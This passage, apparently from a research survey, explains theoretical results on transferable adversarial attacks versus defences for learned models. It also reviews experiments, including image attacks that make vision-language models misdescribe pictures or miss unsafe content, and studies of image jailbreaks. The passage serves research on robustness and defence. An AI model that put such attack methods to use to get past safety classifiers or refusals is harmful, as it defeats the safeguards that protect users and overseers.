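| Active defence | The defender trains and publishes a model and a rule | It runs the rule but computes new answers |
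| Defender facing a transferable attack | The defender publishes nothing | It does all its computation |

Every adversarial defence is also an active defence whose inference phase just runs the published model. A defender facing a transferable attack can run both phases of an active defence after it receives the input. The attacker is then worse off than in the usual active-defence setting, because it has not seen the published model.

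If the inference phase were as large as the training phase, the defender could retrain from scratch after seeing the attack, so the interesting case is a much smaller inference phase. In the main construction of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, training takes a circuit of size S and attackers may have any size proportional to S, but inference needs a circuit of size only slightly more than √S.

### A task built from a long computation

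The task is based on a computation with a very large number of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A snapshot records the full state of the computation after ℓ steps, and ℓ is its level. An input consists of a snapshot, its level and a proof that the snapshot is genuine. A valid answer is any genuine snapshot, again with a proof, whose level is at least

ℓ + √ℓ.

A snapshot is a valid answer to an input at level 100 if its level is at least 110, and to an input at level 10,000 if its level is at least 10,100. There is also an upper limit, but it is too high to matter here. The task is generative because each input has so many valid answers.

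A natural input has level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so half of natural inputs are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and only about one in a trillion is above level 40. This makes the task easy to learn, because a model can store a single snapshot from level 1,000 and give it as the answer to every input up to level 968, which covers practically all natural inputs.

At high levels, however, a snapshot saves most of the computation. Someone who holds a snapshot at level ℓ can produce a valid answer by running √ℓ more steps, while someone who starts from the beginning needs ℓ + √ℓ steps. At level 10¹², that is a million steps with the snapshot and about a trillion without it.

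Three cryptographic tools turn this idea into a learning task:

- **A non-parallelising language** provides the computation. It is a set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in τ steps each. Even a machine that performs many operations at once needs more than τ^η rounds to do noticeably better than guessing on a random question, where η is a constant below 1. The draw at the start of the game picks the question, and everyone can read it.
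- **Incrementally verifiable computation** provides the proofs. A proof stays short however many steps it covers, and anyone can check it quickly. Whoever has a snapshot and its proof can run one more step and update the proof at little extra cost.
- **Fully homomorphic encryption** hides the levels but, as in the circle task, still lets anyone compute on the inputs. Half of the natural inputs are readable and half are encrypted, and an encrypted input requires an encrypted answer.

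An attacker may send anything, so the rule for correct answers also has to cover inputs that are not genuine. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss count every answer to such an input as correct. Otherwise, an attacker could invent a snapshot, claim an enormous level for it and make every defender fail.

### The attack on a published model

Nobody can predict from outside at which level a published model will fail, but an attacker can find out by using the model's own answers. It proceeds as follows:

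1. It takes a low-level snapshot from its samples and gives it to the model as an input.
2. The model returns a snapshot at a higher level, which is itself a possible input. The attacker gives it back to the model and repeats this until the model fails to return a valid answer.
3. Half the time, the attacker encrypts the snapshot on which the model failed and sends it to the defender. Otherwise it sends a natural input that is not encrypted.

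The model has to fail at some point, because otherwise training and the attack together would have carried the computation further than their combined size allows.

Suppose S is 10¹², and ignore constants, logarithms and factors that depend only on the length of the inputs. The defender runs the computation for a trillion steps and publishes a model containing 1,000 snapshots, one for every billion steps. The model answers each input with the lowest stored snapshot that is valid. The attacker starts at level 1 and receives the snapshot from level one billion, then the one from two billion, and so on. After 1,000 calls, the attacker holds the snapshot from level 10¹², the highest one stored in the model.

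Each answer from a different model might reveal less, but every valid answer raises the level ℓ by at least √ℓ. After j answers, the level is at least about j²/4, so about two million calls are always enough to reach level 10¹². If the model takes 1,000 gates to run, the whole attack takes about two billion gates, or one five-hundredth of the defender's size.

The distinguishing rule does not help the defender, because an encrypted snapshot at level 10¹² looks like an encrypted snapshot at level 1. Without encryption, a level of 10¹² would look very suspicious, since natural inputs nearly always have tiny levels. Half of all natural inputs are readable, so the attacker mixes in readable ones only to keep the defender from noticing that too many are encrypted.

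This mixing halves the error rate the attack guarantees, to about 25 per cent, because the attack sends the difficult input only half the time and the model then fails at least half the time. The model may not fail every time because it may answer one encryption of a snapshot correctly and another incorrectly. The attacker therefore tries many encryptions of each snapshot and stops only when the model fails on all of them. If the model answered more than half of all encryptions of that snapshot correctly, this many failures in a row would be extremely unlikely.

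### Why the encryption has to be identity-based

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss first try an argument in which the attacker tests the model only on readable snapshots and encrypts the last one. A defender could exploit this by publishing a model that is weaker on readable inputs than on encrypted ones. The defender could hide the stronger part by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out what it contains. The attacker would stop at the level where the model failed on readable inputs, and the model would then answer the encrypted input correctly.

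The attacker therefore has to test the model on encrypted inputs and read its encrypted answers. A single decryption key for the whole task would not work, because the defender could decrypt every input and flag the high levels if the key were public, and the attacker could not check the answers if it were secret.

Identity-based encryption has a different secret key for each identity, which can be any string of bits. Anyone can encrypt a message under any identity, but only the key for that identity can decrypt it. In the final version of the task, each encrypted natural input uses a random identity and comes with the secret key for a different random identity. The attacker can use this key to make its own test inputs, but not to decrypt the input it came with.

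The attacker collects these keys from its samples and encrypts each test under an identity whose key it holds, so it can decrypt the model's answer and check the proof. The model cannot be strong on the final input and weak on the tests, because they all use random identities and look the same. The defender almost certainly lacks the key for the final input, so it cannot read that input's level.

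### Computing further from the input

An active defence withstands this attack because the attacker's input already contains most of the computation needed to answer it. In the example, the attacker sends a snapshot from level 10¹². The inference phase continues the computation for another million steps, updates the proof and returns the result, which is at level 10¹² + 10⁶. If the input is encrypted, the inference phase does the same under encryption. The level can stay hidden as long as the inference phase allows enough steps for the highest level an attacker could reach.

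A stronger attacker gains little, because its effort grows with the level ℓ while the defender's grows only with √ℓ. If the attacker continues the computation for another 10¹² steps before sending the snapshot, the level doubles to 2 × 10¹², but the defender's answer takes only about 1.4 million steps instead of one million.

These figures assume that nobody can take shortcuts through the computation. The assumption about the non-parallelising language is weaker. It leaves open that a party of size S might reach levels up to about S^(1/η), so the inference phase must be ready to run

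√(S^(1/η)) = S^(1/(2η)) steps.

For S = 10¹², this is about 4.6 million steps when η = 0.9 and about 1.15 million when η = 0.99. The proof requires η to be above ½, because otherwise the inference phase would be at least as large as the training phase. The gap approaches quadratic as η approaches 1.

The defence also requires more of the other two tools than their usual definitions guarantee. The defender continues from a proof that the attacker made, and Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss note that not every scheme for incrementally verifiable computation allows this. Under encryption, the computation needed for a step must not grow with the number of earlier steps. In many homomorphic schemes it does grow, which over a million steps would make the inference phase far too large. A known remedy requires an additional security assumption, and the paper assumes the required efficiency without constructing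 such a scheme.

### From the active defence to the corollary

The inference phase needs only the attacker's input, not the published model or any private information from training, so it also works as an independent defender of size about S^(1/(2η)). An attacker who has not seen the model can do no better than one who has. This one defender therefore answers almost everything correctly against every attacker of size proportional to S, so the task has no transferable attack at these sizes.

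It has no adversarial defence either, by the attack on published models. If we write ρ = 2η and ignore lower-order factors, the two halves of the conjecture come apart:

- For every defender of size S with a cheap published model, some attacker of size S^(1/ρ) fools it undetected.
- No attacker of size S fools every defender of size S^(1/ρ).

With η = 0.99, ρ is 1.98. In the example, a defender of size 10¹² cannot protect a low-compute published model against attackers about a thousandth of the defender's size, or even smaller attackers if the model needs less compute. Yet an attacker of size 10¹² cannot fool a defender that runs for 1.15 million steps.

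Both failures are clear-cut. The errors that an attacker can force on every defender are negligible, but an attacker who sees a published low-compute model can raise that model's error to about 25 per cent with a negligible flag gap.

The theorem, however, covers only published models whose evaluation takes fewer than about S^(1 − 1/(2η)) gates, which is slightly below √S. This limit matters because a defender allowed to exceed it could publish the inference phase, which needs slightly more than √S gates. That model would be accurate on natural inputs and would withstand attackers of size proportional to S, even though they could study it in full. The attackers could still feed the model's answers back to it, but each call would take about as much computation as running the steps on their own, so they would advance no faster than without the model.

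The task therefore has an adversarial defence if the published model may take a million steps to answer. The corollary refutes the direct counterpart of the classification lemma, in which the published model comes from a class fixed in advance. It does not refute a version of the conjecture in which a defender of size S may publish any accurate model it can run. Refuting that version would require a task on which slow published models fail as well.

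### Signatures in place of steps

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give a second task, on which resource-intensive models do fail, but the scarce resource is data. This task replaces the steps of a computation with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce but anyone can verify. Each readable sample contains a new signature, and nobody without the key can make more, so the only way to obtain many signatures is to draw many samples.

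An input at level ℓ contains a proof that someone holds ℓ different signatures, and a valid answer contains a proof for at least ℓ + √ℓ. The proofs are zero-knowledge SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), which are short and reveal nothing about the signatures themselves. An attacker who copies a proof from a published model can use it as an input, but cannot extract the signatures and combine them with their own.

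For a defender who trains on K samples, the active defence works as follows, here with K equal to one million:

1. In training, the defender keeps 250,000 signatures private and publishes a model that contains only proofs, up to level 250,000.
2. After the attack, it draws 4√K = 4,000 fresh samples and takes 500 new signatures from them.
3. It combines all 250,500 signatures into one proof and gives this as the answer to every input up to level 250,000.

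An attacker with at most K/4 samples, also 250,000, cannot produce an input above that level, even with the published proofs. Since 250,000 + √250,000 equals 250,500, the answer is always high enough.

A published model cannot do this. An attacker can obtain any proof the model can produce by calling it repeatedly, until the attacker has a proof that the model cannot improve on. The attacker needs a number of samples proportional to √K · log²n, where n measures the length of the inputs, mainly for their secret keys. The result holds for published models of any polynomial size, so longer computation does not protect them from the attack. The same signature task also works for every polynomial K of at least n, whereas the computation in the other task has to be tailored to S.

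The defence needs information that the published model does not reveal, but the samples that supply it need not be fresh. In the 2025 version of the paper, Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the defender could draw the samples during training and keep them private, with the same guarantees. They prefer to count the samples as part of the inference phase because that is closer to practice.

The signature task does not yield the corollary, because its inference phase depends on the 250,000 signatures from training and so is not a small defender by itself. The task does have a transferable attack if the attacker has far more samples than the defenders. The attacker proves that it has more signatures than any defender can obtain, and encrypts the proof. It sends the encrypted proof half the time and readable natural inputs the other half. The defenders cannot extend this proof, although they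 could extend a snapshot, and they cannot see that its level is unusual.

### Why classification is different

On a classification task, a defender can turn any active defence into an adversarial defence by publishing the same model and moving the extra computation into the distinguishing rule. In that rule, the active defence is used in the private role of the cross-check from the proof of the dichotomy.

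As in that proof, attackers who cause many errors then change the flag rate. The new defence is about as large as the training and inference phases combined, and the published model needs no more computation than before.

With snapshots, comparing the new answer with the published model's can't distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones. On a natural input at level 1, the model with 1,000 stored snapshots answers with level one billion, and the inference phase answers with level 2. Both answers are correct, but they differ on every natural input of this kind, as they do on the attacker's inputs.

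When inputs are readable, the proofs solve this problem because a defender can use them to check an answer without comparing it with another. But the attacker encrypts its difficult inputs. The defender can still run the check under encryption, but it cannot read the encrypted verdict. The attack therefore needs both multiple valid answers and encryption to fool published models without being detected.

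For the same reason, the derivation of the corollary fails for classification. A small defender that answered every attacker correctly would provide the private half of a cross-check, so the task would have an adversarial defence. A counterexample for classification would therefore have to take a different form, but this does not prove that the dichotomy holds for classification at smaller gaps.

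### Mitigation and detection

The first version of the paper, which Gluch and Goldwasser posted in April 2025, compared two ways of defending a model instead of presenting this result as a failed dichotomy. In defence by detection, the defender has to notice when the published model's answers to an attacker's inputs are wrong, while in defence by mitigation it may instead replace them with correct ones. Mitigation is an earlier version of the active defence with a stricter rule about flags, which requires the defender to let nearly all natural inputs through.

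Researchers already knew ways to mitigate an attack without detecting it. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Another method, from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025), removes the effect of backdoors from certain models without finding them. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that a dishonest trainer builds into a model. The method applies when the correct answers follow a linear rule or a polynomial of low degree, because the correct answer for one input can then be worked out from the answers for others. If the rule h is linear, for instance, h(x) equals h(x + r) − h(r) for every r, so the defender can work out h(x) without running the model on x.

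For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. The proof again compares two answers, and it weakens the error bound by a constant factor. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, and the signature task is a counterexample. In that version, detection remained impossible even if the detector could draw any polynomial number of samples.

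A later abstract by Gluch and Goldwasser, still under the old title, added the task with the long computation, which made time a resource as well as data. This made the corollary possible, because an inference phase that depends only on the input can also serve as a defender against a transferable attack.

### Does this describe systems that reason for longer?

Gluch and Goldwasser related mitigation to an industry trend in which developers were trying to make language models safer by moving computation from training to inference. In the October 2025 talk at MIT, Gluch described mitigation as using additional computation to refine a language model's output, and offered the result as a rule of thumb for allocating resources at inference time.

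The theorem supports this reading only loosely. A language model that reasons before it answers uses its trained weights at every step. In the task with the long computation, the inference phase doesn't use the trained model, so its answers would be just as good if the defender had skipped training. The defender trains a model to meet the requirement that the published model be accurate. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that reasoning makes a trained model more robust, and researchers have to test that claim on real systems.

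The attacker's inputs are also unusually helpful to the defender. A snapshot at level 10¹² contains the result of a trillion steps, so the defender only has to compute a million more. A misleading photograph or a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training does not normally contain most of the work needed for a good response.

A reasoning model is not necessarily an active defence either. If its weights are fixed and attackers can run it for as long as the defender does, it is a published model that takes a lot of computation to run, and the theorem on the long computation does not show that such models are vulnerable. A company that gives the public a fast model but answers important questions with a slower system is closer to an active defence. Attackers can practise on the fast model, but the inputs that defeat it may not defeat the slower system.

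The signature task resembles a different practice, in which a system looks up new information after it receives a question. The defence does use what it learned in training, because it combines the stored signatures with the fresh ones. Its advantage lasts only while the attacker lacks the private signatures. If the defender published them, an attacker could add enough signatures from its own samples to prove a level too high for the defender to beat by the required margin with 500 new ones.

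## How does the answer change with the resources of attackers, defenders and learners?

The conjecture's status depends on how much larger one party is than its opponents. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss measure this gap by the relative size exponent ρ, where a party of size S faces opponents of size S^(1/ρ). They suggest that ρ is key to whether a task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence.

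### What is known at each gap

The table uses S = 10¹² and ignores constants, logarithms and factors that depend on input length. "Refuted" means that, under cryptographic assumptions, some generative task has neither an attack nor a defence if the published model takes fewer gates to run than the limit shown.

| ρ | Size of the opponents | Classification tasks | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
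| 1 | 10¹² | Open | Refuted for models below 10⁶ gates |
| 1.25 | 4 × 10⁹ | Open | Refuted for models below 4,000 gates |
| 1.5 | 10⁸ | Open | Refuted for models below 100 gates |
| Just above 2 | Just under 10⁶ | Proved | Open |
| 3 | 10⁴ | Proved | Open |

The limits in the last column come from the size of the attack on published models. The attacker may have to call the model about √S times, so the attack takes about √S times as many gates as the model. The attack must fit within the opponents' size, so the model can have at most S^(1/ρ − ½) gates. As ρ approaches 2, the counterexample covers only models whose number of gates is negligible compared with S. These figures also assume that the long computation behind the task has almost no shortcuts.

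An attack that fools all defenders up to some size also fools the smaller ones, and the same is true of defences against attackers. So if the dichotomy holds at one value of ρ, it holds at all larger values, and if it fails at one value, it fails at all smaller ones. For classification, it may hold down to ρ = 1, or it may fail below some value between 1 and 2.

The row for ρ = 1 is the usual form of the conjecture, where attackers and defenders have equal size. This form is open for classification and false for some generative tasks with low-compute published models.

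### Classification below a quadratic gap

In the proof for classification, the size of the winning side's mixture is about the size of one attacker times the size of one defender. At ρ = 2, the attacker and defender each have 10⁶ gates, so the mixture just fits within the limit of 10¹² gates. At ρ = 1.5, they each have 10⁸ gates, so the mixture needs about 10¹⁶, ten thousand times the limit. One side still wins the game, but it may need a larger circuit than is permitted.

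The same argument allows a smaller gap on one side in exchange for a larger one on the other. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give all circuits in the game the same size, but the proof also works with attackers of size a and defenders of size d, provided that an attacker is large enough to train a model. The mixture then has about a × d gates. With S = 10¹², a classification task must have at least one of the two things in each row:

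| An attack that fools all defenders of size | A defence that withstands all attackers of size |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

In the top row, the gap is ρ = 1.5 for the attack and ρ = 3 for the defence. It is not known whether a row with 10⁸ on both sides would also hold.

Proving that would require running the winning mixture with far fewer gates than its members have in total. This might be possible if the members shared most of their gates, or if a small circuit could generate each member when needed. The existing proof counts the possible opponents but uses nothing about how their circuits work, so it may be possible to improve it.

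A counterexample would need a task on which no circuit of size S can perform as well as the winning mixture. The generative counterexample does not carry over directly to classification, because it has one small defender that withstands every attacker, and in a classification task such a defender would be an adversarial defence. In a classification counterexample, each attack would have to fail against some small defender, without any single small defender withstanding all the attacks.

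### Generative tasks at a quadratic gap or more

For generative tasks, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss ask whether the dichotomy holds with a quadratic gap, or at least with some polynomial gap. The proof for classification doesn't extend to them because two good models may give different valid answers, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

This is a problem only when the defender cannot check answers. Suppose a small circuit can test whether an answer is valid, as when the task is to name a prime factor of a number. The defender can then publish any accurate model and flag every input on which the model's answer fails the test. If the model errs on 1 per cent of natural inputs and an attacker makes it err on 30 per cent, the flag rates differ by 29 percentage points. This method works against attackers of any size, so every learnable task with such a test has a defence. A positive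 answer to the open question would require a way to detect errors that the defender can neither check nor find by comparison.

A negative answer would need a stronger counterexample than the one based on a long computation. In that task, a valid answer to an input at level ℓ must be at least √ℓ levels higher. Suppose we require ℓ^a levels instead, for some a between 0 and 1. A defender who computes further from the attacker's input then needs about S^a steps, while an attacker who climbs by using the published model's answers may need about S^(1−a) calls. Both counts must be at most S^(1/ρ). Since a and 1 − a cannot both be below ½, this proof fails for every ρ above 2, whatever a is.

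The number of calls is a worst case. A model that only looks up 1,000 stored snapshots has none left after 1,000 calls, no matter how large S is. If someone could prove that every model that uses few enough resources runs out in far fewer than √S calls, a smaller a would give a counterexample at a larger gap.

Such a result would still apply only to low-compute models. In the existing counterexample, the defender can withstand all the attackers by publishing a model that runs for slightly more than √S steps. Any statement of the open question should therefore specify how much computation the published model may use, as well as how large the parties are.

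### What attackers gain from size and from seeing the model

Some defences, such as the one for the number task, work against attackers of unlimited size. The general proof cannot produce such a defence, because its mixture of defenders grows with the size of the attackers it must withstand.

Seeing the published model helps an attacker only to the extent that it saves the attacker computation. In the classification proof, the attackers have enough resources to train their own model, so the published one saves them at most the computation needed for training. In the generative counterexample, it saves far more, because the model's answers let the attacker skip nearly all of the long computation.

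In the classification theorem, an attacker may have a model's complete description but be unable to run it. The description must fit into the attacker's circuit, but evaluating the model can take up to about S gates. With S = 10¹², attackers have about 19,000 gates, which is too few to run some of the allowed models even once. The theorem treats having the description as full access, although an attacker who can't run a model can't try out inputs on it.

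### Training, inference and data

In their 2025 paper, Gluch and colleagues gave each party a single resource budget. The 2026 paper separates the resources a defender uses before it sees the attacker's inputs from those it uses afterwards. The effect of this separation depends on the kind of task.

For classification, it hardly matters when a defender does its computation, because it can move the later computation into its distinguishing rule. For generative tasks, the timing can matter more than the total amount of computation. In the long-computation task, a defender with little compute succeeds by starting after it receives the input, while a defender with far more compute but a low-compute published model fails. The successful defender does not use the published model, and Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss leave open whether there is a task on which a robust defender must reuse what it trained.

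A limit on the number of gates in a party's circuit also limits how many samples it can read, but a party with few samples may still have a very large circuit. In the signature task, even a very large circuit cannot make up for missing signatures.

### When learning takes more than the theorem allows

The theorem for classification assumes that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task, so S must be at least about the square of the learner's size. For a learner of a million gates, S is about 5 × 10¹⁶. Training one of today's largest language models takes more than 10²⁵ gates, and even for a learner of 10²⁵ gates, S is above 10⁵⁵. The attack or defence the theorem then guarantees is far too large for anyone to build, even without the proof's very large constant.

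If learning takes more than this, the proof fails at the step where an attacker trains its own model. A published model may then give attackers something they could not have computed themselves, so the game between attackers who have seen no model no longer covers attackers who have seen one.

Making the attackers in the game larger repairs this step but weakens the result. Suppose S is 10¹² and learning takes slightly less than 10⁸ gates. The last row of the table with unequal sizes still applies, so there is either a defence against attackers of about 10⁸ gates or an attack that fools every defender of 10⁴ gates. But defenders of 10⁴ gates are too small to learn the task, so they may fail even on natural inputs, and then forwarding natural inputs would count as an attack. The defence would be a substantial result, but the attack might be irrelevant to any model that people would use.

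By definition, an adversarial defence includes an accurate published model, so only learnable tasks can have a defence. In research on backdoors, where a dishonest trainer supplies the model, defence and learning are separate problems. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls it a central theoretical challenge to find a natural class of functions that a defender can efficiently protect against backdoors but that no efficient algorithm can learn.

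### Does squaring the budget buy a defence?

Gluch and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from their 2025 theorem that a computing budget of about T² is enough to construct a defence against an attacker with a budget of T, whenever a defence exists. By the same rule, failing to construct one with that budget is evidence of a transferable attack.

The theorem does not support the first part as stated. It guarantees that an attack or a defence of size about T² exists, but not that every defensible task has a defence of that size. In the public-key task, a defender large enough to recover the secret key from the public one could publish a model that decrypts every input without error. If the encryption is secure and T is polynomial in the length of the key, recovering the secret key takes far more than T² gates, so one could not find this defence by following the rule.

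The second part has a similar problem. At a quadratic gap, if there is no defence, the theorem guarantees an attack of size about T² that fools defenders of size about T. A defender who has failed to find a defence with a budget of T² is much larger than those defenders, so the attack may not fool it. An attacker with a budget of T could not run the attack. Even a perfect search that found no defence would therefore leave open whether this attacker can fool this defender.

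Real searches are far from perfect. T² leaves out the cost of searching, and there may be as many as 10^7,200 different circuits with only 1,000 gates. How much a failure tells us depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose we start out thinking that a defence of the required size is as likely as not:

| Chance that the search would find an existing defence | Probability that one exists after the search fails |
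|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 49.7% |

A failed search is only strong evidence that a task has no defence if we have a method that usually finds a defence for that task when one exists. We have such methods for some tasks, including the number task. For an unfamiliar task, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

The defender may also not realise that a defence works, because the defence from the general proof may change flag rates too little for a short test to detect. Conversely, a defence may withstand every attack its designers try and still fail against one they did not think of.

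The constant in the rule is also large. With the error bounds used earlier and opponents of a million gates, the mixture in the proof has about 25 billion times T² gates. Some tasks, like the number task, are much easier to defend than the rule implies, and others, like the task with encrypted points on a circle, are much harder.

So the rule is best read as an upper limit on how large a defence needs to be when no transferable attack of comparable size exists. It does not limit the resources needed to find such a defence.

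### Earlier theorems about small changes

The idea that a model's robustness might depend on computation is older than the conjecture. Earlier theorems mostly concern attackers who make small changes to natural inputs, and defenders who must answer correctly and cannot flag inputs.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. There might be no robust classifier, finding one might take too much data or too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm yet. They gave evidence that a shortage of data is not the reason. If every version of a task has a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so squaring the number of candidates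 only doubles the data required.

Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task on which computation is the obstacle to robust learning. A simple linear classifier does well on its natural inputs, and a learner with unlimited time could find a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples. But the pattern a robust classifier needs lies in a hidden set of directions where the data look almost like random noise. To withstand even tiny changes to the inputs, any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data must query a number of averages that grows exponentially with the input dimension. Most standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, learn this way. The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm, although they believe the task is hard in general.

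A related task from 2018, by the same three researchers and Yin Tat Lee, admits something very close to a transferable attack. As *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes it, half of the natural inputs are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and the other half are a 1 followed by a truly random string, so the first bit reveals the class. If an attacker always sets that bit to 0, a classifier has to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. A secret key would make this possible, but no efficient learner can find it.

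A defender could notice this attack because only half of the natural inputs begin with 0. But if the attacker replaces the first bit with a coin toss, the altered inputs pass as natural. Every efficient defender then has to guess, just as in the public-key task of 2026. This classification task therefore had a transferable attack in the conjecture's sense years before anyone stated it.

Degwekar and colleagues strengthened these results in two ways. They used one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to build a task with an efficient classifier that stays correct when an attacker changes up to an eighth of the bits. No efficient learner can find that classifier or any other that resists such changes better than chance. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist, but none that a defender could run efficiently.

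Degwekar and colleagues then proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would be very surprised to get cryptography out of an ordinary task such as recognising images. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that natural tasks with robust classifiers also have efficient algorithms for learning them, which researchers haven't found yet.

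The converse applies only to tasks that Degwekar and colleagues call hard, meaning that a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier an efficient learner can produce. If each classifier has its own attacker but no attacker defeats them all, the task does not count as hard and need not yield cryptography. A version of the conjecture for small changes and parties of comparable size would close this gap. The proved dichotomy does not, because its attacker may be much larger than the defenders, and large attackers can succeed without cryptography.

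All these results limit the defender's computation. Two others concern whether limiting the attacker's computation helps the defender. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2019), Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody found settings in which it does not. According to Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, polynomial-time attackers in these settings are as strong as attackers with unlimited computation.

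Mahloujifar and Mahmoody then showed, with Sanjam Garg and Somesh Jha, that the opposite can also happen. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task and a classifier that unlimited attackers can fool with small changes, but polynomial-time attackers cannot unless they break standard cryptography. The construction uses digital signatures, which an unlimited attacker can forge. The paper also proves that a task can separate limited from unlimited attackers in this way only if some problems in NP are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

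## What do experiments on real models show?

Experiments measure how well attacks transfer between particular models, whereas the conjecture concerns every model that a defender could build within given resources. Researchers usually make adversarial inputs using one or more surrogate models, then measure the transfer rate, which is the share of these inputs that succeed against other models. This rate is often above 75 per cent for the best recent image attacks, but some extensive attempts to make attacks transfer have failed almost completely.

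### Image classifiers

Transfer rates depend on what the attacker is trying to achieve. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared attacks that only had to cause some error with attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong answer, such as making a classifier label a panda as a bus. Images that caused some error transferred easily between large classifiers. Images made with a single model almost never led other models to give the chosen answer, but images made with several models at once did so more often. A transferable attack in the formal sense only has to cause errors.

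Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran dozens of published attacks under the same conditions. The attacks in the table below succeeded if they caused any error. They could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and their only surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The targets include VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT, which has a very different architecture. The last column is for a model trained on adversarial images to make it robust.

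| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49% | 55% | 12% | 40% |
| Ten smaller gradient steps | 99.6% | 37% | 8% | 40% |
| A strong recent attack | 99.8% | 99% | 91% | 61% |

With ten steps, the basic attack nearly always fools the surrogate but transfers less well than with one step, because it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. The recent attack avoids this by randomly varying the surrogate and the image during its search. It fools ViT about twelve times as often as the ten-step attack does, with the same surrogate and limit on changes. A low transfer rate may therefore only mean the attack was weak.

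The rates in the last column overstate the attacks' effect because they include images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Many weak attacks score close to 40 per cent on the adversarially trained model, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that figure. If so, even the strong attack adds only about 20 percentage points.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that such models would describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker. They made the images using three openly available surrogate models, without querying the targets. Another language model judged whether a target's descriptions of the altered image and the chosen picture matched.

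The attack succeeded on average 77 per cent of the time on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and 82 per cent of the time on 14 other models. Two attacks published in 2025 averaged only 2.1 and 0.6 per cent on the same ten commercial models. Chosen errors, which barely transferred in 2016, now transfer to most of the models tested. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit on how much the attacker may change, from 16 to 8, the average on six of the commercial models fell from 81 to 48 per cent.

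Describing a picture is a generative task because many descriptions are valid, so the theorem for classification doesn't apply. The same attack also worked on a question with only two answers, whether an image is unsafe. It cut the share of unsafe images recognised from 76 to 9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 66 to 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) includes a test with another yes-or-no question, whether an image and a text match. An attack made with a small open surrogate succeeded about 69 per cent of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33 and 47 per cent of the time on two small GPT-5 models. The newer models resisted this attack better, but that is weak evidence about other attacks. Nie and colleagues, for example, achieved 77 per cent on GPT-5.4.

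The best attack can also differ from model to model. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested one fixed set of attacks on 15 vision-language models. One type was very effective on some models and unreliable on others, while another succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time on every model. The second type is closer to a transferable attack. An attacker could also choose among several types at random, as in the mixtures in the proof of the dichotomy.

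### A failure to transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest negative result. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The researchers studied more than 40 open models and looked for images that would jailbreak a model whatever harmful request came with them. An image made against one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. Images made against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside that group.

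Some transfer did occur between near-identical models. When the models had started from the same weights and the targets had only received additional training data, an image raised the targets' harmfulness score from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The score on the attacked model was about 88 per cent. Images made against eight models closely related to a target usually worked almost as well as a direct attack. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks.

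Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the numbers it computes along the way. They consider two networks that give the same answer to every input, although the internal numbers of one are a rotated version of the other's. An altered input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker changes the internal numbers of the first network in the most damaging way and makes the same change in the second, the effect on the second is, on average over random rotations, only about

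√(2 / (πH))

times as large, where H is how many internal numbers there are. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2 per cent.

In experiments with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, attacks on inputs transferred between models, but attacks on internal representations mostly did not. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for many vision-language models, an image acts more like a change to the internal representations than like an ordinary input, because the language model inside was originally trained on text. If so, image attacks should transfer only between models with similar representations.

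This is compatible with the success of Nie and colleagues, who found such similarities between their surrogates and two target models. The two attacks also had different aims. Changing what a model recognizes in a picture may depend mainly on its vision component, whereas a jailbreak has to change how the model's language component responds.

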